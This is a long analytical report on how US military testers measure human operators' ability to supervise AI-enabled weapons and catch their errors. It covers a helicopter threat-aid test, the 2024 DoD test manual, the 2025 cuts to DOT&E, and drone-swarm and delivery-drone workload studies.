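The paper also overstates how much the aid raised workload. Its general claim that pilots rated their workload higher with the aid is based on a coefficient of 7.89, which comes from a model that includes the interaction and applies only to missions with many threats. Across all the questionnaires, the average score was about 23 with the aid and 22 without it.

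The small number of missions also weakens any conclusion. The four missions with few threats and no aid account for about two-thirds of all the variation in detection time, and only one of them was at night. A single unusual mission probably does not explain why these four were slow on average, because even if one very slow search caused all the spread among them, the other three would still have been about 0.9 standard deviations slower than average. However, a particular stretch of terrain or a well-hidden threat could have affected more than one of the four.

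The missing questionnaires probably don't explain the workload result either. Four were missing from missions with many threats and no aid, where reported workload was lowest. Those four pilots would have had to give an average score of about 36, twice that of their colleagues, to close the gap with the missions that had the aid.

The two measures are also less independent than they seem, because pilots rated their workload after the mission, when they already knew how the search had gone. A long, fruitless search could have raised their ratings for effort and frustration. In that case, slow detection would have caused the high workload, not the other way round.

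The testers could have separated these explanations by recording when each threat first came into view, or when its icon appeared, and measuring how long the pilots then took to deal with it. That interval depends much less on how many threats there are. Systematic interviews would have helped too, since the explanation about cluttered screens rests on stray comments. The test gives good reason to think that the aid speeds up the search when threats are scarce. The case for switching it off when threats are numerous rests mostly on the pilots' ratings, and I would want to see a clear loss of performance before changing tactics.

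### The errors that nobody counted

A threat-detection aid can put an icon on something harmless or fail to mark a real threat. Thomas and colleagues do not report how often either error occurred or how often pilots noticed. Each icon was a chance to measure supervision, because a pilot had to check whether it was correct. If the testers had recorded whether each icon marked a real threat and what the pilot did about it, they could have calculated the pilots' catch rate and false-alarm rate. They could also have compared how many unmarked threats the pilots found with and without the aid. If pilots found fewer with the aid, that would suggest that they had stopped looking for themselves.

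Neither of the published measures can replace these counts. A team that locked on to the first icon without reading it would have recorded a fast time, and might have reported a low workload because it skipped the work of checking. A careless supervisor can therefore score better than a careful one on both measures. The measures can still help explain why a supervisor misses errors, but only if the testers know that the supervisor missed them.

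### Why testers rely on surveys

Thomas and colleagues attribute the reliance on surveys partly to a lack of expertise. They cite a DOT&E-funded study of staff at the operational test agencies. In 2015, 63% of the professional and technical staff had degrees in the biological and physical sciences, engineering, computer science, mathematics or statistics. Less than 4% had degrees in the social sciences, and only 1% had degrees in psychology. Staff who have never designed an experiment on human behaviour may not know of methods other than rating-scale surveys.

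These figures are more than ten years old, and some of the people who compiled them also wrote the helicopter paper, so they were arguing for more people like themselves. Degrees are also only a rough guide to skills. For example, Chad Bieber, who co-wrote the paper, has a doctorate in aerospace engineering and specialises in human-system interaction, among other things. Expertise alone does not solve the problem either, since the Army's specialists never asked whether Patriot's crews could supervise it.

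DOT&E's own guidance also favoured surveys. From 2014 to 2017 it issued four memos on measuring human-system interaction, all about improving surveys. It told the agencies to follow the academic literature when writing questions, to use established questionnaires where possible, and to give them out systematically across test conditions. The advice was sensible, and the agencies were slowly adopting it. But Thomas and colleagues knew of no guidance on any other method. Some agencies said they held interviews and focus groups, but Thomas and colleagues found that the agencies usually did so inconsistently and did not analyse the results properly.

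Requirements are another cause, because testers check a weapon against the document that sets out what it must do. If that document sets a maximum miss distance but no minimum share of errors that the crew must catch, a weapon can pass even if its crew catches none. In January 2021 the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland held a workshop on the operational testing of AI, with DOT&E's chief scientist among the panellists. The workshop report, *Should you Rely on That AI?*, describes the human operator as "often an afterthought" in AI development. ARLIS recommends that buyers define qualities such as usability as requirements at the start of an acquisition, and that testers measure what they should rather than what is easy to measure. It acknowledges that people do not yet agree on how to define these qualities.

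A catch rate is easier to define than usability because it is the number of errors caught divided by the number that occurred. Choosing the required rate is harder. A requirement such as "crews shall stop 90% of misidentified tracks" gives the program another way to fail, and showing that the program has met it may take a great many trials. Leaving the number out is easier, but a program manager would not omit a radar's required range for that reason.

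The shortage of people to test makes all this worse. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that testers usually run AI software through huge numbers of cases, but for most systems they might get tens of human participants at best. The paper reports on a session at an international summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. The panellists came from the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore, so the problem is evidently not just American. The helicopter test had ten participants. If each of its 22 missions had produced ten recommendations from a machine that was wrong 1% of the time, the pilots would have seen about two errors in the whole test.

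Testing also tends to come late, when the design is hard to change, as Hawley complained about Patriot. By then the program has a schedule to keep as well.

David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, told the summit that many systems assume a human will step in to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check this assumption effectively. They also often ignore the opposite risk, that the human will overrule a machine that was right. The session summary gives an example: a system whose AI is 95% reliable may do worse in practice than one whose AI is 90% reliable, if people find its errors harder to fix. If supervisors caught 20% of the errors of the better AI and 80% of the errors of the worse one, four errors in 100 decisions would get through with the better AI and two with the worse, a reversal that testing the software alone would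 miss.

### Simulated operators

If real crews are scarce, testers could try to simulate them. ARLIS suggests building "digital twins" of operators, computer models of how they make decisions, which testers could run through far more cases than a human crew. It says that this needs much more research and should never completely replace tests with people. Three years later, Helmer said that there was not yet a validated way to do such modelling.

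In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated the crossing of a minefield. A drone scanned each stretch of road, a human or an AI classified it as clear or not clear, and a ground vehicle took the route that one of them chose. The AI was faster than the human, but its accuracy varied more with the terrain. They kept the technical performance the same and changed only how the human and the AI shared the work. In some versions the human had to approve the AI's classification, and in others the human could veto its choice of road but did not have to act.

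How the human and the AI divided the work significantly changed the results, and the effect depended on the surroundings. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines changed how some of the arrangements compared with others. The mixed teams' performance did not always fall between that of a human alone and that of an AI alone. This suggests that testers cannot assume that a weapon's results under one supervisory arrangement will hold under another.

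However, the humans in the simulation were sets of rules. In one version, the simulated approver demanded a little less confidence from the AI after each correct decision, and 20% more after hitting a mine. Real people may well behave somewhat like that, but testers would have to observe them to find out how closely. The simulation can show which assumptions about the supervisor matter most, and therefore which ones testers should check with the few crews available.

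### A gap between two kinds of research

The same gap appears in newer work on AI that carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies four broad assumptions that testers make about a system: that they can specify what it will do, that it will stay the same, that its parts will behave together as they did separately, and that people can supervise it. The paper assesses what current methods can show about the first three but leaves supervision for later research, partly because evidence about supervision comes from experiments on people, which were outside the testing literature it reviewed.

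That was a choice about the scope of one study. The methods do exist, since psychologists have studied how people monitor machines for decades. But the choice fits the staffing figures, in that people who test weapons and people who run experiments on human attention mostly write for different readers. Richard and colleagues give a second, more fundamental reason. A supervisor can learn when to rely on a system only if its performance is reasonably stable. If performance changes from week to week, a catch rate measured in spring may be a poor guide to the rate in autumn.

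They also warn that having an operator present does not prove there is oversight. New systems can strain supervisors because the systems' reasoning is hard to follow and there is less time to intervene. ARLIS notes that autonomy often adds to people's work, because they have to supervise the machine, correct it, and take on extra tasks that others assume they now have time for. A test that measures only the machine's performance will miss these problems.

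### In defence of questionnaires

Surveys are cheap, they do not interrupt the mission if pilots fill them in afterwards, and testers can use the same one for a helicopter and a ship. Outsiders cannot use the published detection times to compare programs, because the times are given in standard deviations, and one standard deviation could be ten seconds or ten minutes. A questionnaire can also reveal strain that does not show in performance. Two crews may find a threat equally fast even if one is at its limit and the other has attention to spare. In the helicopter test, only the questionnaire gave clear evidence that the aid had a drawback when there were many threats.

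But behavioural data can have some of the same advantages. The targeting software also timed the teams without interrupting them, and it recorded a time for all 22 missions, while the testers lost about one questionnaire in six. Where a system already logs what its operators do, using that data may take little effort beyond planning. Other measures of workload, such as heart rate or questions about the situation during a task, need more equipment or more interruption.

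Comparing scores across programs is also of limited use. The helicopter pilots' average of 22 out of 100 suggests the task was easy, but a commander could not learn from that score, or from a questionnaire about how much the pilots trusted the aid, whether they would have noticed a wrong icon.

The main limitation of surveys is that people cannot report an error they did not notice. A supervisor who lets the gun fire at a friendly helicopter, believing it is a drone, will remember a routine engagement and report one on the survey. To find the error, testers need their own record of what the object really was and a log of what the supervisor did.

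## The Pentagon's 2024 test manual: what it requires, and who is left to enforce it

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Among many other things, it requires the services' test agencies to evaluate "the user's ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". A questionnaire cannot measure this ability. To evaluate it properly, testers have to let the system behave unexpectedly in front of a crew and record what the crew does. The manual does not specify how to do this or what result is good enough. Less than six months after the manual took effect, the Secretary of Defense ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, the office that wrote it.

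### What testers have to evaluate

Paragraph 3.3.a(3), on "human-machine integration", lists eight things that testers must evaluate when they judge a system's effectiveness and suitability. The right-hand column below applies each one to the hypothetical gun that guards an airfield.

| What testers evaluate | What it could mean for the gun |
|---|---|
| **(a)** The tasks of the system, "including the human", and what might prevent success | Who classifies, who can veto, and what could delay a veto |
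| **(b)** Usability | Whether the supervisor can find the veto button in a hurry |
| **(c)** Accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload | How often the labels are right, and how many objects the gun can deal with |
| **(d)** How well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected limits | Whether the supervisor knows that heavy rain makes the labels worse |
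| **(e)** Confidence between user and system | Whether the supervisor trusts the labels |
| **(f)** The user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Whether the supervisor stops a shot at a returning helicopter |
| **(g)** Instructions and resources for users | Whether the training course covers false labels |
| **(h)** Effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine team | Whether gun and crew together protect the airfield |

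Other paragraphs of the manual would help a tester who wanted to do this well. Each program's test strategy must explain how testers will evaluate human-machine teaming and include a plan for modelling and simulation, partly to cover "infrequent and dangerous conditions". The Department of Defense mainly has in mind live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing, which combines real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. In an LVC test, a Patriot crew could have watched thousands of simulated friendly aircraft before the computer mislabelled one. The manual also calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators", though only to inform the system's development.

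These provisions give a tester good grounds to ask for the time, crews and simulators needed for a test with seeded errors, but they don't require anyone to run one.

### How little would satisfy the manual

The department sets no metric, threshold or sample size for any of the eight items. Testers could therefore evaluate users' ability to react to unexpected behaviour by freezing the gun's display once in front of three operators. If all three reached for the stop button, the testers could report that this ability was excellent. They would still know almost nothing about whether operators would notice a mislabelled helicopter, because it looks like any other hostile object, while a frozen screen is obvious.

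The word "unexpected" is also a problem, because the most dangerous errors may not look unexpected to the supervisor. In 2003 the Tornado appeared on the Patriot crew's screen as an incoming missile, which is normal for an air-defence crew to see in a war. A tester could reasonably read item (f) as covering only malfunctions, such as a gun that swings the wrong way, and leave out errors that look plausible.

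Item (e) covers "the existence of confidence" between the user and the system. By all accounts the Patriot crews had plenty of confidence, but a tester needs to know whether their trust was calibrated to the system's reliability. A crew that believed every label would do well on item (e) and badly on item (f), so a test report needs to show the two results side by side.

The manual oddly defines workload as "how much work the system can handle". This more naturally means the capacity of the gun alone, because items (d), (e) and (f) treat the user and the system as separate, and item (c) itself refers to how quickly the system responds to the user. Item (a) does count the human as part of the system, so the phrase could also mean the capacity of the gun and its supervisor together. On the first reading, testers could report that the gun can track 200 objects at once without asking how many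 of them a person can check. They could also use the NASA-TLX, but item (c) doesn't require it.

The department is much more exact about the AI model. Test agencies must define what makes a test adequate, and the manual's examples are measures of how varied the test data are and how closely they match the conditions of use. It gives no similar example for how many crews to test or how many errors each crew should see. The glossary defines accuracy, precision and recall, but not workload, trust or human-machine teaming.

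Recall is the share of real cases that a model correctly identifies. If the cases are the system's errors and the supervisor has to identify them, recall is the catch rate. The department therefore already had the formula but applied it only to the machine. Precision, the share of positive identifications that are correct, is less suitable for assessing a supervisor. The hypothetical supervisor who caught 8 errors out of 10 and wrongly stopped 50 correct actions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 14% (8 out of 58 vetoes), mainly because only 1% of the recommendations were wrong. The false-alarm rate of 5% is a fairer measure of the supervisor's judgement.

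The manual also does not apply to reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled; the name does not refer to human supervisors. The department promises to update the manual when test procedures for the other types mature. The manual does, however, tell testers to plan for "hallucinations", a fault of generative AI. It is also unclear how testers should treat a drone that recognises targets by supervised learning but steers by reinforcement learning. The department's general instruction on operational testing still applies to such a drone, so its "human system interface" would still count towards suitability. But item (f) might not apply, even though a supervisor may find it hardest to anticipate a machine that learned by trial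 and error.

Leaving the numbers out is defensible, because the manual covers everything from mine-clearing robots to missile defence and no single catch rate would suit them all. A supervisor who misses one error in ten may be good enough for a robot that digs up harmless scrap metal, but not for a gun near a civilian air corridor. The people who know the mission can set a better figure in each program's requirements and test plan. But the department could have required each program to choose a figure and justify it, as it requires test agencies to define when their data are adequate. Without that requirement, a program can satisfy item (f) with a paragraph of prose that contains no figure.

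### The directive and the guidebook

The manual requires test plans to satisfy Directive 3000.09 where it applies. The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic developmental and operational tests, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. The weapon has to work as intended against enemies who adapt to it. If the developers change the weapon after its initial operational test, testers must make sure its critical safety features still work.

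On a gun that depends on its operator to stop mistakes, the supervisor is arguably a critical safety feature. An update that slows the software could leave less time for a veto, and one that changes the symbols could make errors harder to see. The directive relies mainly on regression testing to check updates, in which testers rerun earlier software tests, automatically where they can, to see whether anything has broken. Automated tests don't involve a crew, so an update can pass them even if it leaves the supervisor unable to stop mistakes. Neither the directive nor the manual sets a figure for what a supervisor must catch. The directive is under revision, so these requirements may change.

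The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers non-binding advice for the earlier stages of testing. It is franker than the manual, stating that models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together "are not yet comprehensive or mature". It also says that evaluating such teams takes more than questionnaires, as Thomas and colleagues argued eight years earlier after the helicopter test.

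The guidebook recommends different tests depending on the supervisor's role. If a human must approve each action, testers should concentrate on whether the interface communicates the system's recommendations well enough for an informed decision. If the human only monitors the system, testers should assess whether it can detect anomalies and alert the human, and whether the human responds effectively.

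That advice for monitors doesn't cover the errors that matter most here. If the gun's software could detect that it had mislabelled a helicopter, it could hold fire by itself. The supervisor is there to catch the mistakes that the software doesn't detect, which come without an alert. A crew could answer every alert in a test within a second and still catch none of these silent errors.

Elsewhere the guidebook has most of what a better test would need. It describes failure path testing, in which testers feed a system invalid or unexpected inputs to see how it responds. If testers also put a trained crew at the screen, without telling the crew what was coming, they could see how the crew responds. The guidebook recommends measuring what operators perceive, understand and predict, and allowing for stress, workload and fatigue. It warns that these measures take significant investment to validate.

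Immaturity is a fair excuse for not setting a pass mark for trust, which researchers measure in many ways, but a weaker one for not counting errors. Although the Department of Defense correctly notes that reaction time and accuracy may not capture the nuances of human performance in a complex system, a tester doesn't need a mature theory of teamwork to record that a crew saw 20 false labels and stopped 11. The real obstacles are finding enough crews, keeping the errors secret, and paying for the simulator.

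The guidebook also covers less than its title suggests, because it leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, such as software that recommends targets to a headquarters. The officer who approves those recommendations has the same job as a weapon's supervisor and can miss the same kind of error. The 2024 manual would still apply to operational testing of such software, unless the software uses generative AI.

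### Who would notice a weak test

Since the manual has no pass mark, a lot depends on who reads the test plans. The manual uses the word "enforces" for only one official, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, and only for systems that this official approves at each stage of development. The heads of the services and agencies are supposed to follow the procedures themselves. For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E approves exceptions and its staff review the plans. In practice, the DOT&E action officer who follows a particular weapons program is best placed to object that a questionnaire does not satisfy item (f).

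On 27 May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff and put its senior civilian leaders on leave. It also ended contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

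The size of the cut depends on the starting point. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians on the staff at the time of the order. A reduction to 30 is therefore a cut of 76% from the authorised posts, 72% from the filled posts or 63% from the Military Times count. GAO figures published in June 2026 show that the office later recovered some posts.

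| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Front office** | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| **Air warfare** | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| **Naval warfare** | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| **Space and strategic warfare** | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| **Land and expeditionary warfare** | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| **Cyber assessment** | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| **Unassigned** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total of these rows** | 89 | 30 | 45 |

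The rows for May 2025 add up to 89, not 126. The other 37 posts may have belonged to units that the reorganisation closed and the table leaves out, but GAO does not explain the difference. Most of the regained posts went to space and cyber. Land warfare lost 15 posts and regained one, and air warfare lost ten and regained two. Many armed drones and ground robots would presumably fall to those two areas.

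The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 to 173, after staying between 237 and 266 in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. Some of the 92 programs left the list for reasons other than a lack of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists finished tests, cancellations, mergers and DOT&E's own judgement that a program no longer needed oversight among the reasons. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per authorised civilian post rose from about two before the staff cut to nearly four in January 2026. This comparison is rough because the posts include administrators and leave out military staff.

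DOT&E doesn't oversee most programs on the Pentagon's fast track, the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets the services prototype and field a weapon without many of the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110, as Military Times reports. Manual 5000.101 applies to fast-track programs too, but if a program isn't on the list, no action officer at DOT&E has to approve its test plan. DOT&E's staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational tests. A service in a hurry to field a drone would have an obvious reason to do this, though the staff didn't claim that it had already happened.

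DOT&E also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which had sponsored a research program on how to test AI. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) summarises the program after its first year. Ten research organisations took part, and one of the researchers was Zoe Szajnfarber, who later co-wrote the minefield simulation. The program mainly studied training data, digital models of weapons, cyber security, and how to evaluate an AI system when testers know little about its algorithms. Measuring supervisors does not seem to have been a major part of the work, so the closure probably did little to set that back. But someone else will now have to take responsibility for the manual's promised update on reinforcement learning and generative AI. DOT&E has since created a post of Technical Director, who may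 take it on.

The end of contractor support had a more immediate effect. The Institute for Defense Analyses, whose researchers analysed the helicopter test, manages much of the Pentagon's raw test data for DOT&E. When its work stopped, action officers had trouble getting those data for about two months, according to GAO. The institute also had specialists in human behaviour, while the services' own test agencies had very few in 2015. The gap that staff named was in electronic warfare, and GAO's review does not establish whether DOT&E lost expertise in human behaviour.

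### The case for the cuts, and the evidence of harm

In his order, Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" at DOT&E, that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons, and that cutting them would save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made the argument about speed more bluntly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

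This argument has some merit. An extra year of testing leaves troops without the new weapon for that year, and if the old one is worse, the delay can lead to deaths. Duplication is also plausible, since the services run their own tests and DOT&E then analyses the data again. But DOT&E does the second analysis because the services have an interest in the result, so some duplication is intended. The savings are hard to check. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of the armed services committees wrote to the Pentagon to ask who had calculated the $300 million and how (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They also wrote that the Pentagon had still not justified the reorganisation or sent Congress the analysis of its effects that lawmakers had required.

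*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Military Times, 2025) cites unnamed insiders who suspected that the cuts were partly a response to DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the President's planned missile-defence system. Officials had worried that the office would slow the project down and make it more expensive. The sources may well have opposed the cuts, and the order itself does not mention Golden Dome.

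Early testing can save a program time by avoiding late redesigns, the problem that Hawley described with Patriot. But a separate GAO review in 2025 found that Pentagon policies for major programs and for the fast track mostly lacked practices such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' feedback along the way.

GAO's case against the reorganisation is weaker than some headlines suggest. GAO concludes that DOT&E has less capacity for oversight and that this raises the risk of "undocumented" shortfalls in weapons that reach troops, but it does not identify any such weapon with a fault that the old DOT&E would have caught. Much of its evidence about the effects comes from interviews with DOT&E's remaining staff, who know the work best but have a stake in the size of their office. GAO also says the changes streamlined some processes, and it made no formal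 recommendations.

Supervisors are a further reason for caution, because DOT&E did not reliably get the human side measured even when it was fully staffed. Its earlier memos dealt only with surveys. The manual was the first sign in this record of a broader demand, and DOT&E had it for only five and a half months before the cuts. Nobody can say whether a full staff would have used item (f) to insist on seeded errors. A smaller staff, with each person covering more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, seems less likely to do so.

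Outsiders also now find it harder to learn about gaps in testing. By 31 July 2026 DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. The reports had disclosed the Army's missing Patriot simulator and the phases that the Army left out of a later test. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is real, since AI is good at piecing together scattered facts, but many of the reports had been public for years, so adversaries probably have copies. The law also requires DOT&E to produce an unclassified version.

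### More for supervisors to do

While DOT&E shrank, the Pentagon made plans that would give supervisors more to watch. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes beyond the expected move to human monitoring and suggests that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. Some weapons would then have no supervisor. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

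The department has approved this doctrine but not published it. The passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they describe where the Pentagon expects to go rather than authorising any particular weapon. Doctrine doesn't set test requirements, but it affects what a realistic test would look like, because testers have to try a weapon in the way troops will use it. If officers are going to monitor actions that AI has started, testers will learn little about how well officers do this from a test in which they approve each action. The Pentagon announced in June that it was building a network of AI agents to support command and targeting decisions. Such agents probably depend on generative AI, which the 2024 manual excludes.

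A larger change may come from Autonomous Warfare Command, a proposed headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programs. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department has approved the command's mission and wants it to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. As of early December 2026, the command was still a plan. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, though according to the memo the Secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

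The new command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and the department wants it to have some of the powers of a military service, including over acquisition. If it gets those powers, someone will have to decide whether the services' operational test agencies will test what it buys or whether it will create its own. The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, doesn't mention testing. The memo also called for guidance to the services by 4 December on career fields for robotics. That could help supervisors, because people who make a career of supervising machines might get more than the rote drills that the Patriot crews had.

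Congress could settle some of this in the annual defence authorisation bill. The House narrowly passed its version for fiscal year 2027 in July 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final text in late November.

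The previous year's act is law, and it shows the limits of legislation. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. Warren and her colleagues argue that GAO's audit proves the Pentagon is not complying, but the Pentagon can reply that "enough" is a matter of judgement. A requirement about supervisors could be harder to dispute. Congress could require the test report for every operator-supervised weapon to state how many errors the crews faced, how many they stopped in time, and how many correct actions they stopped by mistake. DOT&E could check that a report includes those three numbers even with 45 civilian posts.

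## Trials with drone and robot swarms: measuring one supervisor's workload

The 2024 manual requires testers to evaluate how much work a system can handle, which for a swarm depends partly on how many robots one person can supervise. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, let researchers study this in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program, where teams sent drones and ground robots through mock towns at military training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of one team's commanders at the last exercise and answered its title's question "Yes!" That seems fair if supervising a swarm means directing it through a mission, but the trial did not test whether the supervisor would notice the swarm's mistakes.

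### One commander and about 100 robots

The exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The robots, small commercial models that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, had to search buildings, find a "high-value target" and secure it. The commander sat out of sight of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them in a model of the town. Commanders mostly dealt with groups of robots. They started phases of a plan the team had written beforehand, or ordered a task such as watching a building, and the software could pick suitable robots nearby.

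Only two people served as commander, usually taking turns. Both had helped to develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. Adams and colleagues explain that a team member had to do the job because of the swarm's size, the cost, the safety risks and the unfinished technology. But American law defines operational testing as testing by typical military users, and these two were far from typical. They also had help from colleagues, who changed the drones' batteries and watched for safety problems, and from the experimenter, who relayed radio messages to and from the commander.

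On the main days of data collection, the commander had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, by the paper's count, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that worked the same way on the display. The largest swarm had 140 physical vehicles and 60 simulated ones, but both commanders ran it together. Rain moved the first day's five shifts into a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were simulated. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, RISE, whose developers used the same exercise to ask whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

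In other ways the trial was more realistic than most laboratory work. The team averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, and the commander's room was so cold that the hand controllers needed warming. Radio links failed, and simulated enemies disabled many of the robots early on.

### How the team estimated workload

The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate the commander's mental, auditory, speech and physical workload. It added a figure for visual workload and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

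The software came from laboratory work reported in *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020). Participants supervised a simulated aircraft while walking between screens, and the experimenters varied the workload by changing how often something needed attention. The software had learned to reproduce workload values from IMPRINT Pro, a modelling program that assigns numbers to tasks, such as 4.0 for the speech in a conversation. The OFFSET scores are therefore estimates, based on the commander's body and voice, of the workload values a model would have assigned to a different job.

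Several readings were also missing. No eye tracker would fit under the headset, so Adams and colleagues used the average visual workload from the laboratory model. They did the same for speech on the shifts where they had no recordings. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift. On the five shifts when it worked for part of the time, only 21.9% of the readings were good, and the team replaced the bad ones with random values around the average. Because noise helps determine the mental and auditory estimates, some of the variation in the scores was random.

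The formula for the overall score was:

score = 100 × (measured parts + average values for missing parts) ÷ 70.4

The highest total in the laboratory model is 70.4. An average for visual workload is reasonable for estimating the commander's typical load, but it hides peaks. If several drones fail at once and the commander's true visual workload rises 10 points above the average on the model's scale, the total score should rise by about 14 points, perhaps from 50 to 64, which is overload. With the visual value fixed at the average, the score stays at 50. Adams and colleagues argue that all the components of workload are very unlikely to peak together, which is probably right, but a peak in one component can push the total over 60.

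They classified 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates as overload. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. The commanders' own ratings, given aloud roughly every ten minutes, averaged between 22 and 37 out of 100 on the first seven shifts with ratings. Both results suggest the work rarely overwhelmed two experts, though the exact percentage deserves little weight.

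Measuring how often a supervisor catches errors would have required errors to occur, and the exercise produced few of the kind that matter most for a weapon. Printed square codes stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs, and the robots looked up each code in a table. A robot could fail to read a code, but it had little chance of mistaking a civilian for an enemy. The codes let the team test a large swarm without first solving target recognition, but they also removed the step at which the airfield gun might label a friendly helicopter as hostile.

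### The delivery pilots who missed the weather

Adams later led a study that avoided some of these problems. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) measured visual workload with an eye tracker and recruited professional pilots from the drone-delivery company Wing. They analysed data from six pilots, having excluded a seventh because the simulator settings were wrong.

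| | OFFSET | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisors** | Two developers of the system | Six trained company pilots |
| **Setting** | Mock town at an Army base | Simulator at a pilot training facility |
| **Vehicles** | About 100 or more, some simulated | About 30 in the air, then 76 on average |
| **Job** | Direct a swarm through a mission | Watch for aircraft and bad weather, and pause flights if necessary |
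| **Estimates in overload** | 3.2% | None |
| **Underload cut-off** | 25 or less | Below 20 |

Each pilot did two one-hour sessions, with about 30 drones in the air in the first and about 76 in the second. The average workload score was about 29 in both. Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

That is too strong a conclusion from six pilots, especially since all of them did the harder session second. Many said they did not know what to expect in the first session, and their own workload ratings fell afterwards. Practice may have cancelled out the effect of the extra drones. Giving half the pilots the larger number of drones first would have helped separate the two effects.

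The result is still plausible for this job. Wing's software assigns and flies the deliveries, and one command stops new departures across the whole fleet. If a crewed aircraft crosses the area, the pilot overseeing the drones faces much the same decision with 76 drones as with 30. But a supervisor who has to check each weapon's targets gets more work with each additional weapon, so the finding does not carry over to that job.

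The study also raises doubts about the workload scale. Before comparing the results, the researchers used IMPRINT Pro to predict them, with a formula in which each extra drone adds less work than the one before:

*w* = *a*(1 + 0.5 ln *n*)

Here *a* is the workload of watching one drone and *n* is the number of drones. The result is 2.7*a* with 30 drones and 3.2*a* with 76, an increase of about 17%. For the whole job, the model predicted average scores of about 78 and 92, well above the overload line of 60, while the sensors gave 29. Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to the model, and the pilots' low ratings support this view. However, the sensor software was trained on values from IMPRINT Pro. If the model and the sensors can differ by 50 or 60 points on a new job, testers should not rely heavily on a fixed overload line.

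About 52 minutes into each session, an experimenter changed the weather report on the pilot's screen to conditions in which the pilot should have paused the flights. More than two minutes later, the pilots were asked whether they expected to change the system's status. In the first session, four of the six gave answers scored as wrong, probably because they had not noticed the new report. Three still answered wrongly nearly six minutes after the change. Their average workload during this part of the session was normal, at 28 or 29.

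Even so, the pilots answered 93% of the awareness questions correctly in that session. The weather change was the only event that required a pause, so for most of the hour the correct answer to two of the three questions was "no". The average therefore stayed high despite the failures on that event.

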